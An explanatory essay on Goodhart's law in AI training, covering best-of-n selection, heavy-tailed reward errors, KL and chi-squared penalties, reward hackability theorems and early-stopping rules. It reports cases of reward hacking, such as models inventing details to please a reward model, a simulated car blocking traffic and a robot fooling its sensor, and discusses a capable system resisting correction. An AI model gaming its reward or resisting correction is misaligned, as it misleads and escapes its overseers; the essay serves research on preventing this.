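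Wang and Huang compare the trained model with the ideal division of effort, not with the model before training. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each improves with the square root of the effort it receives, and the model has 10 units of effort to divide. The ideal is 5 units each. If training makes the scored quality count twice as much as the other, the model splits its effort 80 to 20. But if training also makes the model more capable and raises its total effort to 30 units, the unscored quality gets 6 units, so it improves even though its ideal share is now 15. Wang and Huang also accept that an unscored quality can benefit from effort on a related scored one. Their theorem doesn't establish whether any quality gets worse during training, and applying it to a real language model still requires specifying what "effort" corresponds to.

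#### Answer length

Friendly remarks displace information when a chatbot's answer is tightly limited, say to a hundred words. Chatbots usually have more room than that, and training can make their answers longer. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models, and for one pairing of model and reward model, the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens.

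Many answers also contain unnecessary words. *HAPO* (2025) describes a training method that made a small reasoning model's answers 49% shorter while accuracy fell by only 2%. In *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026), a mild penalty on length raised a model's accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions from 40.8% to 44.0%. But doubling the penalty cut accuracy to 31.9%, and doubling it again cut it to 4.6%, with most answers only one or two tokens long. Typical length changed little across the three penalties, so answers being too short can't fully explain the collapse.

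#### Model capacity

A network has a fixed number of parameters, so using more of them for one skill may leave fewer for others. *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (2023) reports that small versions of the model FlanT5 gained about 10 points in mathematics, but their general abilities declined. *Scaling Reasoning without Attention* (2025) reports a similar result for a model with 7 billion parameters. A version specialised in mathematics improved on every mathematics benchmark but did worse than the general version at writing code.

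However, the specialised version was also trained on mathematics problems in place of more general data that included code, so it may have lacked practice with code rather than the capacity for it. Repeating the comparison with a much larger model would help separate these explanations, because a shortage of parameters should matter less in a larger model.

#### Probability

The probabilities that a model assigns to all possible answers to a prompt must add up to 1, so training that makes one answer more likely must make others less likely, regardless of the model's size. This is the clearest example of a fixed total in a language model, but it doesn't determine which qualities will get worse.

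Suppose that after a failed booking, a model curtly admits the error 50% of the time, admits it and suggests another flight 30% of the time, and falsely claims success the other 20%. If users approve most of the suggestion of another flight, training will make that answer more likely, and the share of honest answers will rise from 80% towards 100%, although nobody scored honesty. If they approve most of the false claim, that share will fall towards zero. The probabilities must sum to 100% in both cases, but whether honesty rises or falls depends on which answer is rewarded.

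Some qualities, such as variety, belong to the whole spread of answers rather than to any single answer. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer must give less varied answers, however good that answer is. It takes further tests to tell whether such a loss is an effect of Goodhart's law or an ordinary trade-off.

#### When nothing is scarce

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the qualities left out of the proxy did not all get worse together, so omission alone is not enough to make a quality decline. The researchers trained a Qwen model and a Llama model against a reward model from each family. They matched the reward models for accuracy, and neither could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and the Llama one to signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up.

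The researchers then asked the models about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Before this training, the models invented details 83% and 95% of the time. After training against the Qwen reward model, they did so 97% and 100% of the time. After training against the Llama reward model, they did so 17% and 30% of the time, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Training without any check on the facts made fabrication more common with the Qwen reward model and much less common with the Llama one.

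The models also tended to adopt a wrong answer when the user suggested it. Neither reward model raised or lowered the score for this, and the tendency changed little during training, although in one pairing the model gave so few definite answers that the estimate is very uncertain. These experiments used small models and only two reward models, but they are evidence against the idea that training draws effort away from every unscored quality. Lack of space doesn't explain the fabrication either, since admitting that a study doesn't exist takes fewer words than inventing a summary of it. The fabricating models had learned to give a kind of answer that scored higher and was incompatible with honesty.

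A developer can learn more from the reward model's preferences than from a list of what it omits. For example, they can compare the scores of paired answers that differ mainly in the omitted quality. If the worse answer scores higher, the difference directly pushes training towards it. If the scores are equal, that pressure is absent, but selecting answers for a high score can still weaken the link between score and goal for purely statistical reasons.

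## Why does a correlation weaken once outcomes are selected on it?

An answer can score highly because it is good or because of an error in its favour. Picking the top scorers therefore selects for both quality and favourable errors. This happens even if the errors are purely random and qualities don't compete for resources.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this effect regressional Goodhart and distinguish it from extremal, causal and adversarial variants. The four often occur together, but each has its own mechanism.

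### Four variants of the law

The regressional variant affects any proxy that differs from the goal at all. For example, a reward model's scores contain some noise because it learned from a limited number of human judgments. If a developer uses the model to pick the highest-scoring of n answers (best-of-n), that answer will on average be worse than its score indicates. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable.

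In the extremal variant, selection reaches outcomes so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds. One cause in machine learning is underfitting, which means using a model too simple for the data. Suppose an answer L hundred words long has quality L − 0.1L², and raters have only compared answers of up to 100 words. In that range the squared term subtracts at most a tenth of L, so a straight line fits well. But the line keeps rising for longer answers, while true quality peaks at 500 words and falls back to zero at 1,000.

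In the causal variant, people act on a system to raise the proxy, and their action changes how the proxy relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind-speed model used to build windmills, which then slow the wind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system in which the user's taste drifts towards whatever has been recommended. The user's original taste carries as much weight as 50 recommendations in the proxy but only five in the goal, so the proxy underestimates how far the system will change the user. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer this as compelling evidence about real recommender systems.

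In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims exploits the proxy. Suppose a company helps label a public set of comparisons and always prefers answers that recommend its product. Few ordinary answers mention the product, so a reward model trained on the comparisons will still agree with other raters almost everywhere. But best-of-n will pick out the few answers that do mention it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise the related possibility that an attacker could add training data designed to make very large errors more common.

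Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so it can fail only in the regressional or extremal way unless someone has tampered with the proxy. This makes it the simplest case for studying the effect of selection alone.

### The best of a hundred answers

Let the proxy be M = G + ξ, where the goal G and the error ξ are independent standard normal variables. Suppose we draw 100 answers and keep the one with the highest M. The largest of 100 standard normal values is 2.51 on average, and M has a standard deviation of √2, so the selected answer's expected proxy is 3.55. G and ξ contribute to M in the same way, so each accounts for half of this on average, and the expected goal is 1.77.

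The winning answer's score overstates how well it meets the goal. But the winner is still much better than a random answer, which has an expected goal value of 0, and drawing more answers would improve it further.

The correlation between M and G falls from 0.71 across all answers to 0.30 among the top 1% on M. It weakens because selection narrows the range of M, cutting its standard deviation from 1.41 to 0.44, while the part of G that M doesn't predict varies as much as before. An extra point of M still predicts an extra half point of G, so a weak correlation among top scorers is not by itself evidence of harm.

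El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation still goes to zero, but the goal still rises without limit. They call this "benign" Goodhart.

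The same reasoning applies to a quality that nobody measures. Suppose honesty and the proxy are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. An answer whose proxy score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected honesty 0.5z standard deviations above average. The best of 100 answers by proxy score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy, and so about 1.25 above it on honesty. Because expected honesty rises linearly with the proxy, selecting answers with a higher average proxy score also raises average honesty, and selection alone cannot lower any positively correlated quality in this jointly normal case.

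If the correlation were −0.5, honesty would fall by 1.25 standard deviations because dishonest answers would tend to score higher on the proxy. A quality that correlates positively with the proxy at first and then declines needs another explanation. The relationship may bend at high scores, or the errors may be larger for bad answers or occasionally enormous. Training can also change the relationship itself, as in the causal variant.

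### How a useful proxy can pick bad answers

Rare answers hardly affect a correlation, but they can make up most of what is selected. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. Two have a probability of 49% each. One of these has an acceptability of 0.9 and a reward of 0.62, and the other has an acceptability of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48. The third has a probability of only 2% and the lowest acceptability, 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest reward, 0.64.

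Across the model's ordinary output, reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88. Best-of-n gives these averages:

| Answers drawn | Reward | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Selecting from four draws mostly replaces the mediocre answer with the good one. With 100 draws, the bad answer appears at least once 87% of the time, and it is selected whenever it appears.

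Wrong answers can also win because their scores vary more. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse problems where each answer is either correct or wrong. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong answers normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3. A correct answer usually beats a wrong one, so best-of-n helps at first. But the highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so the top wrong score rises faster than the top correct one. It catches up at about

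n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

which is about 260 here. If the wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.25 instead, the figure would be about 3,000. As n grows beyond this point, accuracy heads towards zero. This is compatible with the best-of-100 result, because the chance that an answer is correct no longer rises steadily with its score.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in simulations where the goal could take any value within a range. The errors were normally distributed, with a wider spread for worse answers. In four of the six settings, the average goal value peaked and then fell as n increased to 512, and in the worst case it ended below that of a random answer. In one of those four settings, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

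### When the errors have heavy tails

Even errors that are independent of the goal can cause a decline if a few of them are enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

Suppose a proxy score is the sum of an answer's goal value and an independent error. If both are standard normal, a score of 10 is about 72 billion times more likely to come from 5 of each than from a goal value of 0 and an error of 10. High scores therefore come from both a high goal value and a large error. If the goal value is still normal but the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1, an error above 10 has a chance of one in 1,000. An error above 5 is more likely, at one in 125, but the goal value would also have to exceed 5, and the chance of that is only about one in 3.5 million. Nearly every answer that scores above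 10 will then have an ordinary goal value and a huge error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out the case of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the result is weak Goodhart. Exponential errors above a given level exceed it by the same average amount, however high the level is. Good and bad answers that pass a high cut-off therefore pass it by the same average margin, so the correlation between goal and score among them is zero. If the average error is 0.1, the average goal among top scorers stops rising at about 0.9.

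Strong Goodhart occurs when errors follow a power law, such as one where the probability of an error above x is proportional to 1/x³. Errors above x then average 1.5x, so the average amount by which they exceed x grows with x. With a cut-off of 10, an answer whose goal value is 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and its expected proxy if it passes is 15. An answer whose goal value is 1 needs an error of at least 9, and its expected proxy if it passes is 14.5. Among the answers that pass, a higher proxy therefore predicts a lower goal value. As the cut-off rises, the average goal value increases at first, then falls back towards 0.5, its level without selection.

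These results depend on which tail is heavier. If the goal has a heavier power-law tail than the error, a very high score probably comes from an exceptionally good answer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that in this case the correlation among the top-scoring answers approaches 1.

The theorems about limits also don't show how much selection it takes for the problem to appear. In a numerical example where the error was small overall but had the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found strong Goodhart only among roughly the top one in four million. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. With six or fewer, the goal had started to fall by n = 512 at every level of correlation they tried. With 30, it was still rising at that point, although in theory it must eventually fall.

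#### What independence rules out

If the error is independent of the goal, further selection can lose earlier gains on the goal but cannot leave it worse than before selection began. A better answer can pass any cut-off with a less favorable error, so better answers always pass at least as often as worse ones. "Catastrophic Goodhart" here means ending with no gain. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares the term to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a skill completely but doesn't become much worse than random at it. The post assumes independence because it is about the regressional variant and because earlier work covered competition for resources.

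When a metric's errors depend on the goal, stricter selection on the metric can lower the expected value of the goal without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the errors average zero and have the same variance for every value of the goal, but have heavier tails for worse answers.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the goal value is never negative, averages 1, and tends to be small when the error is large. Among answers with a high proxy value m, the average goal value is about 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter error tail. At m = 10, it is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. The lighter tail is worse here because an error of a given size then comes with a smaller goal value. So even with a reliable measurement of the error's tail, we would also need to know how the error depends on the goal to predict the damage.

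### A huge reward for a small KL divergence

The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to limit the harm from errors in the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail. If the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, other policies can have arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

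Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ under the reference policy, so a reward above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. If a new policy produces such rewards once in 100 answers and otherwise behaves as before, the average reward rises by about 15, because rewards above 1,000 average 1,500. The new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.15, less than a quarter of that for best-of-4. A policy that instead produces rewards above 100,000 once in 10,000 answers also raises the average by about 15, but with a divergence of 0.0024. If rewards were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.15 could raise the average by at most 0.55 standard deviations.

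If the goal is light-tailed under the reference policy, a tiny KL divergence from that policy allows only a tiny change in the goal's average, whether or not the goal is independent of the error. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, then the goal's expected value under the best policy grows without limit as developers weaken the KL penalty.

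The unfavourable theorem shows that a bad policy exists, but not that training will find it. To find such a policy, training would have to come across answers that the reference policy almost never gives. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately made rewards heavy-tailed by raising the size of each one to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of answers but makes extreme rewards far more influential. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on the transformed rewards from a smaller reward model. Under a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, but the score from a stronger reward model, used only for evaluation, rose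 and then collapsed.

The change would not have affected best-of-n, because it uses only the ranking. Best-of-n also can't make any answer more than n times as likely, whereas the first policy in the example above raises the probability of a reward over 1,000 by a factor of ten million. Heavy-tailed errors can still cancel the benefit of best-of-n, but it can't reach an enormous average reward with a negligible KL divergence.

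### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

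Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used it in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. This is far from the case in the theorem, where a policy gains an enormous reward at a very small KL divergence.

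However, the search covered a tiny part of a space of more than 10^2000 sequences, and later attacks have been more successful. Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they describe an attack, TOMPA, that finds nonsensical text with abnormally high rewards.

A single measurement can also hide differences between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail of the score distribution separately for 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers to each, and found wide variation. But they use "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many answers score close to the maximum of 1, so the variation isn't evidence of rare, enormous errors.

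Light-tailed errors should not cause over-optimisation if they are also independent of the goal, but experiments with other reward models have found over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent, since whatever produces a large error may also make an answer bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

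Yano and colleagues found one such form of dependence. They used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which is the condition under which wrong answers get the highest scores when n is large.

Failures at moderate n seem to be uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were correct at least as often as answers overall. All six exceptions involved writing code. In three, choosing by score was harmful from the start and reduced accuracy by 8 to 17 percentage points. One of these three reward models was a 7-billion-parameter Starling, from a family that Kwa and colleagues had found to be roughly light-tailed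 on chat text.

The shape of the score distribution was also a poor warning sign. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to predict where a smaller n would give better results on the other half. They rated each predictor on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The spread of the highest scores got 0.36, the share of top-scoring answers that were correct got 0.98, and the reward model's overall accuracy at ranking answers got 0.97. The last two can be measured only if someone knows which answers are correct.

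## Can an imperfect reward function be safe to optimise?

The theorems about tails depend on the distribution of a proxy's errors, which developers rarely know. A stronger guarantee would be that raising the proxy can never lower the goal. Researchers have looked for rewards with this property in a more general setting than choosing one answer, where a system makes a series of decisions and each one affects what it faces next.

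At each step, the system is in some state, such as a robot's position in a house, and takes an action, such as moving or cleaning. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The state and the action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. Over time, a policy therefore visits each combination of state and action with a certain frequency, and its total reward is

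J = Σ frequency(s, a) × R(s, a)

where the sum covers every state s and action a. (Researchers usually give later steps less weight.) The environment limits which frequencies are possible, but the total reward is just a weighted sum of them. Most of the results below depend on this.

### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a goal "hackable" if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, and "unhackable" otherwise. A tie in either ranking doesn't count as an opposite order.

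Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the unrewarded kitchen can cancel out the advantage of one rewarded room but can't outweigh it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. Rewarding rooms equally when their values differ can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that rewards all three equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although together they are worth only 2.5.

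In these examples the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random, the proxy that omits only the kitchen, which was unhackable, becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, with 90% probability, gets 0.9 on both the proxy and the goal, while one that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the goal. Switching from the kitchen to the attic therefore raises the proxy score but lowers the goal score.

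Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment. When all policies that can choose at random are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that every policy gets the same total. Each reward has a direction in which its total rises fastest as the frequencies change. If the proxy and the goal have different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Such a change is always possible when all of a policy's probabilities can be adjusted freely. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't prevent this, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

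A finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, has gaps between its members, so if we gradually turn the proxy's direction away from the goal's, two policies will tie before any pair swaps places. At that point the proxy differs from the goal but is still unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a proxy always exists for a finite set, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they had missed: the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. There may be very few pairs that can tie in this way. One environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, and so six pairs, but for any ranking of the four that a reward can produce, only one pair can tie without making all four equal.

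Language models don't fit either case exactly. They sample their outputs at random, but they have far fewer parameters than there are possible texts to continue, so training can't adjust every probability independently. The theorem about all policies therefore doesn't strictly apply to them. Skalse and colleagues give one example of an infinite but restricted set of policies that allows an unhackable proxy, and another in which the same proxy is hackable. They still expect learned rewards to be "almost certainly hackable".

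Calling a proxy reward hackable is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because training may never reach the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. But if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, the dishwashing reward is hackable with respect to everything people value. They accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". To predict whether optimising a proxy will actually make things worse, we also need to know which policies training is likely to reach.

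### How training turns away from the goal

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. The frequencies that a system can achieve form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, usually in many dimensions. Each corner corresponds to a policy without randomness.

For a simple case, suppose a robot divides its time between the kitchen, the bedroom and standing idle. The possible divisions form a triangle. The proxy pays 2 for time in the kitchen and 1 for time in the bedroom, while the goal values them the other way round. Idling is worth nothing on either. If training starts from an equal division and always raises the proxy by the steepest route, it goes through these stages:

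| Stage | Kitchen | Bedroom | Idle | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No idle time left | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first, training follows the proxy's direction and turns idle time into kitchen time. The goal rises too, as it must whenever the angle between the two rewards' directions is less than 90° (here it is 60°). When idle time falls to zero, training reaches a face of the polytope. It can then raise the proxy only by moving along the face, which means moving time from the bedroom to the kitchen, and the goal falls. If the angle had been less than 30°, kitchen time would have been worth more than bedroom time on the goal as well, and the goal would have continued to rise.

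As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the trouble starts when a resource runs out, in this case the robot's time. But this proxy includes everything the goal does and only gives the rooms the wrong weights.

In a larger problem, training can meet many faces and change direction at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that on the steepest route, the proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next. Later stretches therefore tend to be closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction and are more likely to lead away from the goal, which is why declines tend to come late in training.

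Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy reward first improves the true goal and then harms it. They used small artificial environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff to fall off, branching trees, and networks of up to 512 states with random connections. In each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the goal, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the goal reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

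This percentage is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail, because it depends on the mix of environments and proxies, and developers don't choose rewards at random. In further tests on random networks, the fall tended to be larger and to begin sooner when the proxy was further from the goal. The fall was also slightly larger for systems that gave more weight to future rewards. The number of states made no significant difference.

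#### When to stop

Developers can also use this geometry to decide when to stop training. Suppose they know that the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a training step could lower some goal within that angle exactly when the step's proxy gain per unit of distance is less than sin θ times the gain per unit of distance in the proxy's own direction. Their rule is to stop just before the first such step.

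In the robot example, the rate along the face is half the initial rate, and sin 30° is one half. With a limit of 60°, the rule stops training when idle time runs out and the goal is at its peak of 1.33. But the same limit would stop training there even if the proxy matched the goal perfectly, and the goal would then reach 1.67 instead of 2.

The rule kept true reward from falling in all of Karwowski and colleagues' tests, but stopping early also meant giving up reward. The average loss ranged from about 10% in the random networks to 44% in the cliff grids, even after counting the cases in which stopping early helped. They accept that unrestricted optimisation can produce a better result, and recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

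The rule also needs a reliable limit on the angle. Training stops too soon if the limit is too high, and if it is too low, performance on the goal may fall as far as it would have without the rule. Developers could estimate the angle from expert judgments of the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues also describe a procedure that optimises until a decline becomes possible, then collects better information about the goal before continuing. They prove that it reaches the best policy if the information keeps improving until no uncertainty remains.

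### Doing no worse than before

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set a more modest standard, requiring only that the proxy and the goal have a positive correlation r across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy produces a policy that scores lower on the goal than the reference policy does.

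*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues', and the robot example shows the difference. If the reference policy divides its time equally, the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.5. This pair is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, and training past the peak is over-optimisation. But the goal's value ends at 1, where it began, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call the result reward hacking.

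In one example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a few self-driving cars share a simulated road with human drivers. The goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. When the researchers optimised speed alone, a self-driving car stopped on the slip road and blocked the cars behind it. Traffic on the main road then moved quickly because it didn't have to let anyone in, while the blocked drivers waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation in ordinary traffic didn't reveal the problem.

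#### The bound

If the danger lies in behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows, a penalty on such behaviour should help. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

goal gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the change from the reference policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares how often the new policy and the reference policy visit each state-action pair. It is the average ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the reference policy's, taken over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The bound doesn't cover policies that do things the reference policy never does.

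In the robot example, χ² is 2/3 when idle time runs out. In the original units, the bound guarantees that the goal has risen by at least 0.18, and the actual rise is 0.33. At the end of training, χ² is 2 and the bound guarantees only that the goal is no lower than its starting value. The goal has in fact returned to that value.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it is much less sensitive to extremes. An answer that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as about 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared one. Kwa and colleagues' theorem about huge rewards at a small KL divergence relies on this lower sensitivity. In the earlier example, a policy raised the chance of an enormous reward from one in a billion to one in 100. That policy has a KL divergence of only 0.15 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

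The bound can prevent hacking without allowing any progress. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both the proxy and the goal, but no policy gets the bound above zero. They also construct cases in which maximising the bound leads to the best possible policy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive a tighter version from the worst goal compatible with the correlation. When the robot's idle time runs out, their version guarantees the full rise of 0.33. Their training method also had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' in every environment they tried. But neither version gives any guarantee about states that the reference policy never visits.

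#### Tests against a KL penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five settings: traffic, a simulated pandemic, insulin dosing for simulated patients, a small chatbot, and a robot that waters tomatoes. The proxy in the pandemic setting ignored the political damage from restrictions, and the one for insulin prioritised saving money. The tomato robot could stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato appeared to be watered.

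The usual KL penalty in RLHF compares action probabilities, while the bound concerns how often a policy visits each state and action. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs at the penalty strength that worked best.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, visits | χ², visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
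| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the trained policy did much worse than the reference policy in every setting. In the insulin setting, whether the penalty compared actions or visited states mattered far more than whether it used KL or chi-squared divergence. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time barely differs from the reference policy in its actions, but over many doses the patient's glucose can move far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty based only on actions can almost never guarantee that performance on the true goal won't fall.

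A chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt has no later states to reach, so penalising actions is the same as penalising visits. The only remaining choice is between chi-squared and KL, and the evidence for chi-squared is weak. Its advantage was 0.13, while the results with the KL penalty had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. The chatbot had only 1.4 billion parameters, and the "true" reward was itself the score of a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on that score directly because they found that it too could be hacked with enough optimisation. The distinction between actions and visits should matter more for AI agents that use tools or hold long conversations, since their early actions affect later states.

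The results also depend on information that developers may not have. The researchers could pick the best penalty strength because they could measure the true reward. The bound gives a recommended strength based on r, but estimating r requires some true rewards for the reference policy's behaviour.

### Does optimisation need a fixed limit?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that general-purpose AI needs a "principled limit" on optimisation, because optimising without one is liable to end in loss of control. Their argument combines mathematical results with several assumptions.

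Maier and colleagues start from the fact that a trained model never fully satisfies its training objective. The shortfall is the sum of three errors, which arise because the network can't represent the ideal function, its data are finite, and training doesn't find the best parameters. They treat all three as never negative, but imperfect training can reduce the total, since stopping early often gives better results on new data than fitting the training data fully. Even so, no training method can do better than the best function the network can represent, so the first error always remains. This limit is mathematical, while the claim that real networks can't represent the ideal function exactly is a safe empirical observation. Maier and colleagues add that the objective itself never fully captures what developers want, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and are sometimes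 inconsistent. This is also hard to dispute, but the gap isn't necessarily harmful, as in the example of the robot with a proxy less than 30° from the goal.

To argue that a gap between the proxy and the goal leads to harm, Maier and colleagues use theorems by El-Mhamdi and his co-authors, in which strong Goodhart can occur when the error has a heavier tail than the goal. They acknowledge that the proofs cover particular families of distributions, and call strong Goodhart only a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. Their reason is that the error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. This intuition is unproven, and having many sources of error doesn't by itself produce a heavy tail, because the sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, which is light-tailed.

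The experiments don't settle the matter either. In about four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' cases, optimising an imperfect proxy caused no fall in the true reward, even under the strongest optimisation they tried. However, the environments were small and their rewards had fixed limits, so enormous errors were impossible.

Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can find the point of decline in advance, because nobody can write the goal as a formula. But developers can often measure a goal they can't write down, for example by asking people to judge a model's outputs at intervals during training. They could then stop training when the judgments get worse.

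The reply to this also assumes instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different aims will tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist correction, because doing so helps with almost any aim. If that is right, a capable system might prevent its developers from correcting it once they notice a decline. Maier and colleagues say explicitly that this part of their argument is conditional, and cite critics who doubt that such behaviour is inevitable.

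They propose either stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or restricting the model's size so that it can't be optimised beyond a certain point. But if developers can't locate the point where decline begins, they can't tell whether a limit falls safely before it. Karwowski and colleagues' rule can set a limit only because it starts from a known maximum angle between the proxy and the goal. Developers would need similar information about the gap to choose a limit for a general-purpose model, and Maier and colleagues argue that they can't have it in advance.

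## How much optimisation against a learned reward model is too much?

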